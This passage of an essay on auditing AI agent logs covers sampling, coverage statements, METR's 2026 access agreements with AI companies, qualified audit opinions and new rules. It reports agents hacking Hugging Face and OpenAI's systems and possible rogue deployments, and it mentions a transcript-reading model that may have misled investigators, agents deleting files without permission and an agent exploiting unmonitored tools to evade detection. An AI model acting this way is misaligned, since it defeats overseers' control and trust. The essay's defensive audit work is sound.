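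Risk-limiting election audits work in much the same way, checking a reported result against a random sample of paper ballots. Officials prepare a ballot manifest, which lists every box and how many ballots it holds. They must not take these numbers from the voting machines, because a faulty machine's errors could then go undetected. In Colorado, officials generate the seed by rolling ten-sided dice at a public meeting, and a program uses it to pick ballots, such as ballot 305 in box 12.

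Sometimes the box doesn't contain a ballot 305. Jorge Bañuelos and Philip Stark showed in 2012 that the audit remains valid if the auditors treat any ballot they can't find as the strongest possible evidence against the reported winner. Similarly, international auditing standards require accountants to count an item as an error if they can't check it by any suitable method.

Suppose the seed picks 200 transcripts, the company can't produce six of them, and two of the other 194 are bad. The share of bad transcripts in the sample is between 1% (2 in 200) and 4% (8 in 200). If the company replaced the six with clean transcripts, the auditor would see 1% and no sign that any were missing, much as with the replaced chats in the *New York Times* case.

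The company should explain each missing transcript, and the auditor should check the explanations where possible. For example, a deletion log may show that a user removed a chat in October, before the company published its manifest. The auditor should be much more suspicious if a transcript disappeared after the seed was announced. Even with a good explanation, the auditor doesn't know what the transcript contained, so the upper limit stays at 4% unless there is other evidence of its contents.

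### What companies have let METR see

Outside evaluators have gained much more access to AI companies in 2026, but mostly on terms the companies negotiated. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their written reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI agents.

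The companies could not veto the final report, but until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project for any reason without METR telling anyone. It could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

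METR is unusually open about how its relationships with the companies affected the work. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", but stands by its conclusions.

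The option to leave silently weakens Grossman and Milgrom's argument, because readers can't hold a withdrawal against a company if they don't know it took part. METR's website lists Amazon as a past partner in piloting frontier risk assessments, but Amazon isn't one of the four companies in the report. Amazon may have joined a different pilot, but outsiders can't tell under the report's terms.

METR had reasons to accept these terms. Companies took part voluntarily, and some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit its reports for company approval. The pilot gave METR more access and editorial independence than before. In a related argument about its Hugging Face investigation, METR worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

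The compromise affects some of METR's conclusions more than others. METR found that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no obvious motive to make their agents look more dangerous, so favorable selection would have made this finding less likely. Information the companies withheld could more easily undermine METR's more reassuring conclusion, that agents couldn't have made such a deployment highly robust. But METR also ran its own tests on the models, and the companies couldn't choose those results.

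Later engagements have had different terms:

| Engagement in 2026 | The company's power over the report | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Redact non-public information, or leave silently before approving its use | Which redactions it considered highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation, July to August | Set the scope and redact non-public information | The scope and terms, and whether important information was missing |
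| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Veto publication or redact any part | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic, from October | Redact information in agreed categories, without a veto | What access it had, and whether it agreed with the redactions |

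OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to seven questions and to events between June 26 and July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the starting date as July 7, when nearly all the transcripts begin. The scope excluded the agents' use of message boards during training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The message-tracing test measured coverage only within the chosen dates, so even a perfect result would not have covered these events.

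For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, this version contained examples of worrying behavior and of how the monitors had responded. After seeing them, the reviewers thought that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. They recommended publishing four of the withheld items.

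Companies sometimes withhold evidence for other reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't judge it for themselves. METR was still able to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR wrote that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

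The strongest terms so far are in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to 春夏冬, six people received company hardware, desks and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though those examiners have legal powers and METR's access is voluntary on Anthropic's part. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it has the final say on whether information falls into a category it may redact.

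In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outsiders can evaluate the evaluators too. She also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. That is a fair point about many safety claims, but a failure rate for a defined behavior in a defined set of logs is specific enough to check. A company could publish the manifest's hash, the seed, the program and the number of missing transcripts without revealing anyone's conversation.

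### When the transcripts are private

Even METR's employee-like access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. An evaluator may therefore be able to study how Anthropic's staff use its agents but not how the same agents behave for customers. The company has good reason to withhold customer data, since transcripts can contain medical records, source code and business plans that belong to someone else.

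A partial solution is for the auditor to read the transcripts on the company's premises and take away only counts and approved quotations. The Hugging Face investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could read unredacted transcripts, but their published report could quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100. They also couldn't return to the transcripts while writing, so when they described an agent that had agreed to a risky experiment, they couldn't confirm whether the agent had run it.

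Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. An auditor could reduce this risk by bringing a model from another developer, preferably one that can run on site so that the transcripts never leave the building.

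Reading on site protects privacy but doesn't change who picks the transcripts, so an auditor still needs the manifest and the random draw.

If the company won't let anyone outside read customers' transcripts, it can run the auditor's classifier itself and return only the totals. Suppose the seed picks 5,000 transcripts and the company reports that the classifier labeled 40 of them bad. The auditor can't tell whether the company ran the right classifier on the right transcripts. But if the company publishes a hash of all 5,000 labels before a second random seed picks some of the transcripts, someone independent can check those labels, perhaps a lawyer or accountant whom the customers accept.

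Suppose the company has relabeled another 40 bad transcripts as clean. If the checker reads 100 of the supposedly clean ones, there is a 44% chance that the 100 include none of the 40. Reading about 360 reduces that chance to 5%. Someone outside the company would then see 360 private transcripts instead of 5,000.

Totals can reveal private information too. If the auditor asks how many transcripts mention a certain person and a rare disease, an answer of "one" may expose that person's diagnosis. The company can refuse such narrow questions or add a small random number to each answer. An error of about five hardly matters when the true count is 400, but it makes a count of three useless, so adding random numbers works least well when the auditor is counting rare failures.

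The company can also ask the customers in the random sample for permission. If 80 out of 200 say no, the auditor has to treat their transcripts as missing, and the worst-case range for the failure rate is 40 percentage points wide. The company could narrow that range by counting failures in those 80 transcripts with an automated search, if the contracts allow it, but nobody outside the company could check the labels by reading the transcripts.

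## Reporting what the audit covered

Most readers of an audit report can't inspect the transcripts, so they need enough information about the sample to judge the conclusions for themselves. The coverage statement describes what the auditor could have seen, what the auditor saw and what remained out of reach. It has ten items, and leaving out any of them can hide an error:

| Item | Error a reader can't detect without it |
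|---|---|
| Target population and dates | Someone applies October's rate for paying customers to free users or a newer model |
| Sampling frame and who built it | The company left awkward runs off the list |
| Known exclusions and their sizes | The behavior is common among runs the auditor could never have drawn |
| Sampling unit | The auditor drew steps but reported a share of sessions |
| Who selected the transcripts, and how | Someone picked them by hand, or drew some types more often without weighting them |
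| Numbers at each stage | Transcripts disappeared between two stages without explanation |
| Missing and replaced transcripts | Clean transcripts took the place of bad ones |
| Reading method and its error rates | The readers overlooked cases or counted false alarms |
| Redactions | Masked text hid the behavior in transcripts that count as clean |
| Unmet requests | The company steered the auditor toward convenient evidence |

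The auditor should report the size of each exclusion, because "some customers had switched logging off" could mean 0.1% of runs or 40%. If the size isn't known, the auditor should write "unknown", since readers may take a blank for zero. The report should also list unmet requests, which are the easiest item to forget. If an auditor asks for three months of logs, receives one, and doesn't mention the request, readers will think the audit was planned to cover only that month.

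### A filled-in example

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a company's agent deletes customers' files without permission. The coverage statement might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population and dates | All 2,000,000 runs by paying customers, October 1–31, 2026. The results expire when the company changes the model or the agent's permissions. |
| Sampling frame | The company built a manifest from its usage records and published its hash on November 5. We looked for 3,000 random billing records in it and found them all. |
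| Known exclusions | 120,000 runs (6%) by customers with zero retention and 40,000 (2%) that users had deleted |
| Sampling unit | One run, whatever its length |
| Selection | Our program drew runs with equal probability from those with stored text, using a seed from a public lottery on November 10. |
| Numbers at each stage | 2,000,000 billed, 1,880,000 logged, 1,840,000 still stored, 4,000 drawn, 3,992 delivered, 3,988 readable |
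| Missing and replaced | The company couldn't find 8 runs. We accepted no replacements. |
| Reading method | An AI model flagged 160 runs. Two people read all of these and confirmed 20 cases. They also read 1,000 random unflagged runs and found none. |
| Redactions | The company masked personal names and file names. In 4 runs, this hid whether the user had approved a deletion. |
| Unmet requests | We asked for September's runs, but the company had kept only those its monitor had flagged. It refused to ask zero-retention customers for access. |

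Twenty cases in 3,988 readable runs is a rate of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.31% to 0.77% that accounts only for chance. But the AI model may have overlooked some cases. People checked 1,000 of the 3,828 runs it didn't flag and found no bad ones. If it had missed 10, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result, so it probably missed at most 9. The 8 missing runs and the 4 masked ones could also be bad, so the sample probably contains between 20 and 41 bad runs. Allowing for chance as well, the rate among runs with stored text is between 0.3% and 1.4%, with at least 90% confidence.

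The 12 missing or masked runs are 0.3% of the sample, but they could raise the number of cases by more than half. When the behavior is rare, the auditor may learn more from recovering these runs than from sampling another thousand.

From the coverage statement, the auditor can conclude that the agent deleted files without permission in 0.3% to 1.4% of October runs with stored text. The auditor can't shorten this to "the agent deletes files without permission in 0.5% of customers' runs," because the auditor knows nothing about the 8% of runs without stored text, and the manifest could be missing up to another 0.1%. The rate for all October runs could therefore be as high as 9.4%.

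### Wording for each kind of claim

The table gives suggested wording for each kind of claim an audit might make. The second column is for a random sample like the one above, and the third is for 500 transcripts that arrived with no explanation of how they were chosen.

| Claim | Random sample from a known frame | Unknown selection |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "We confirmed 20 runs in which the agent deleted files without permission." | "We confirmed 10 such runs. They show that this happens, but not how often." |
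| Prevalence | "Among October runs with stored text, the rate was between 0.3% and 1.4%. This excludes 8% of all runs." | "Ten of the 500 transcripts show the behavior. We don't know how they reached us, so 2% is not an estimate of the agent's rate." |
| Trend | "The rate rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points from October to November. Logging, sampling and reading methods stayed the same." | "We received 10 cases in October and 20 in November. We can't tell whether the agent's behavior changed." |
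| Difference between systems | "Agent A's rate was 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than agent B's. We sampled and read both in the same way." | "We received more cases from agent A than from agent B. We can't tell which one fails more often." |
| Absence | "We found no case in 3,000 random runs with stored text. If we recognized every case, the rate among such runs is probably below 0.1%." | "None of the 500 transcripts shows the behavior. This puts no limit on how often it occurs elsewhere." |

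The trend and comparison figures assume 20 cases in one sample of 4,000 and 40 in the other, and they account only for chance variation.

Auditors who "found no evidence of unauthorized deletions" should state the number of runs they read and the main exclusions next to that finding. The finding alone could describe an audit of three runs or 3,000, and other people will quote it without the coverage statement.

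### Disclosure rules for opinion research

Opinion researchers already disclose much of this information. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research covers surveys, but also studies that closely resemble transcript audits because they classify existing text, such as social media posts. Members must describe the population, the dates, the unit of analysis, the source of the data and the rules for including or excluding items. They must also discuss any data they excluded or replaced. If the organization that collected the data didn't provide some detail of the sampling, they must say so.

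When people classify the text, researchers must report how many coders they used and whether they measured the coders' agreement. When AI classifies it, they must describe the AI's task and how people validated the output, or disclose that they don't know. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, warn against assuming that an AI model's performance on one task will carry over to another, or that its past performance will last. An auditor reporting on autumn agent logs therefore shouldn't quote an AI reader's error rates from spring chat logs. Rothschild and colleagues also advise against relying only on AI models to evaluate AI output.

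The rules on reporting precision are stricter when researchers don't know the inclusion probabilities. In 2015, AAPOR began to allow measures of precision for nonprobability samples under certain conditions (AAPOR, 2016). Under the current code, researchers who report such a measure must define it and describe in detail how they specified the underlying model, validated its assumptions and calculated the result. Otherwise, they must disclose that they used a nonprobability method, state that they provide no measure of precision, and explain what this may mean for their conclusions.

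This would mean that an auditor with 500 complaints, 10 of them about real failures, couldn't report "2%, with a range of 1.1% to 3.6%" without first validating a model of which customers complain. Reporting a range from the sensitivity analysis described earlier would be more honest, as long as readers don't mistake it for an ordinary margin of error. According to the 2016 guidance, its advice may also help with probability samples that have high nonresponse. That would include a random draw of 200 transcripts in which 80 customers refuse access.

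The code has two weaknesses as a model for audits. Only researchers who use probability samples have to describe the segments their sample doesn't cover, although a collection of screenshots usually has much worse coverage. And even they don't have to give the sizes of those segments.

### Audit Cards and assurance levels

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting the context of AI evaluations. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also states the auditors' justifications, assumptions and limitations.

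Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, by how thoroughly they covered each subject. A score of 2 meant comprehensive reporting, 1 meant minimal reporting and 0 meant none.

| Subject | Average score | Reports with any information |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 | 20 of 20 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 7 of 20 |
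| Selection of auditors, conflicts of interest, contracts | 0.15 | 3 of 20 |

The seven reports that described access each scored only 1. The three that covered selection and contracts mostly described the people hired for human comparison tests, not the main auditing team. None of the 20 reports gave criteria for when its findings would become obsolete.

The scores measure how thoroughly the reports disclosed information, not how good the evaluations were. They also predate METR's 2026 reports, which describe the terms of access in detail. None of the six parts of an audit card is specifically about sampling, and constraints on data sampling come up only under limitations, so an auditor could complete the card without explaining who chose the transcripts. Attaching the coverage statement to the card could fill this gap.

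Staufer and colleagues interviewed experts who said that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and often read them at a high level. This is another reason to put the main exclusions in the conclusion itself.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, come closer to a coverage statement. They recommend that every audit report list the risks and types of information that the audit excluded and give the reasons, including denial of access. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, the top two of which they consider infeasible for now. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. A level usefully summarizes how much the auditor had to take on trust, but two audits at the same level could cover very different shares of the runs, such as 92% and 40%.

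### Qualified opinions

*International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* requires financial auditors to change their opinion, or refuse to give one, when missing evidence could mean that material errors go undetected. If any undetected errors could be material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which endorses the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence. If they could be both material and pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which means giving no opinion. Errors are pervasive if, for example, they extend beyond specific items or could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts.

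When a company's managers restrict an audit enough to affect the auditor's opinion, the auditor must first ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor informs the board and looks for other evidence. If there isn't enough evidence, the auditor qualifies the opinion or, in more serious cases, withdraws or issues a disclaimer, which states that the auditor gives no opinion. Under the stricter US standard, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 3105* (2017), the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client significantly limits the scope of an audit.

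The approach fits some AI audits well. Suppose the company in the example claims that its agent deleted files without permission in fewer than 2% of all October runs. Even if the rate among runs with stored text were 1.4%, the claim would be false only if about 9% of the runs without stored text included unauthorized deletions. The auditor could write: "In our opinion, except for the possible effects of unauthorized deletions in the 160,000 runs we could not read, the company's claim is correct."

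This wording follows a PCAOB rule that the exception must refer to the possible effects on the accounts, not to the limitation itself. "Except for our limited access" would leave readers to work out what the auditor might have missed. The PCAOB also rejects "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough, and it makes the auditor, not the client, responsible for describing the scope.

Accountants can often judge a gap by the amount of money involved, but this practice carries over less well to AI systems, whose worst failures may all be in a small gap. Suppose the company also claims that its agent never sent a customer's password to an outsider, and the auditor found no such case. A single case among the 160,000 unread runs would make the claim false, so the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion on passwords, even though a qualified opinion would be enough for deletions.

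Under the international standard, accountants who decline to give an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. An AI auditor should instead give a separate opinion on each claim. Otherwise, the unanswered question about passwords could keep readers from learning a well-supported rate for deletions.

The PCAOB's rule on client-imposed limits would also produce too many disclaimers. Companies often withhold customers' data for good reasons, and METR's agreements with companies allow redactions. If most reports carried a disclaimer, readers couldn't distinguish a company that withheld 1% of its runs from one that withheld 60%. Upper and lower bounds on the failure rate show that difference.

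The company could also avoid a qualification by narrowing the auditor's assignment. Under the PCAOB's rules, an audit of only the balance sheet has a limited objective but no scope limitation, if the auditor has full access to the underlying information. An AI company could similarly hire an auditor to examine only "runs with stored text", which would raise coverage in the example from 92% to 100% without adding any transcripts. To prevent this, the coverage statement should compare the target population with all of the product's runs.

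Financial and AI audits differ most in what happens when the auditor lacks evidence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally doesn't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has qualified the opinion because of missing evidence or has issued a disclaimer, which means declining to give an opinion. Listed companies therefore have a strong reason to give their auditors what they ask for. AI auditors can borrow the wording and the steps for challenging a restriction, but an AI company that receives a disclaimer can usually keep selling the product, so they will have much less force until a regulator, insurer or large customer insists on a clean opinion.

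### What current rules require

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, six companies promised to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their safety controls work. An independent committee of each company's board must receive the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

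Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the White House published in December for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
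| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments also don't specify which logs the auditors may see, who selects those logs, how much of the traffic the auditors must cover, or what they must publish. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor and later show that auditor 200 transcripts the company chose itself.

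The EU has legal powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), the AI Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A draft implementing regulation would make this more specific by adding model weights, hosting infrastructure, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. Employee-level access could include any logs that staff can open. But evaluators would still need a way to choose among millions of logs, and they may be unable to read the runs of customers with zero retention.

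The EU's Digital Services Act is more explicit about audits, but its audit rules apply only to very large online platforms and search engines, meaning services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An AI agent comes under these rules only if it is part of such a service. The companies must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to all relevant data. If the auditor can't examine something, the report must explain why. A supplementary regulation requires auditors who use samples to make them representative. These duties resemble several items in the coverage statement, but the rules set no minimum coverage and largely let the auditor decide whether a sample is representative.

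Outside these laws, guidance on disclosing access is rare. Only two of the 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined required or recommended that evaluators disclose their access and resources.

### Confidential annexes

Companies may object that a detailed coverage statement exposes their customers. If it lists 3,412 excluded runs by a hospital in Vermont, readers can probably identify the hospital and see how heavily it uses the agent. The auditor can usually prevent this by merging small groups and rounding the figures. Rounding the total share of excluded runs to the nearest percentage point changes the worst-case limit by at most half a point.

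The objection that the statement shows where oversight is weak is harder to answer. If the auditor reports that the company's monitor doesn't read runs in a certain developer tool, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that came across the report could use that tool to avoid detection.

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would receive a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and disputes over redactions could go to arbitration. The coverage statement could be divided in the same way. A confidential annex would name the unmonitored tool, and the public part would give the tool's share of all runs. The company could publish the name once it monitors the tool.

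A confidential annex can also be used to hide embarrassing facts. To limit this, the contract could let the auditor decide what belongs in the annex, or send disagreements to an arbitrator. The public part should still state how many items the annex contains and whether any of them weakens the conclusions. A published hash of the annex would let a regulator check later that nobody had changed it.

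The total share of unread runs and the numbers of missing transcripts and unmet requests should always be public. An attacker who learns that the auditor couldn't read 8% of the runs still doesn't know which ones, but without that figure, readers can't tell whether the worst-case failure rate is 2% or 60%.
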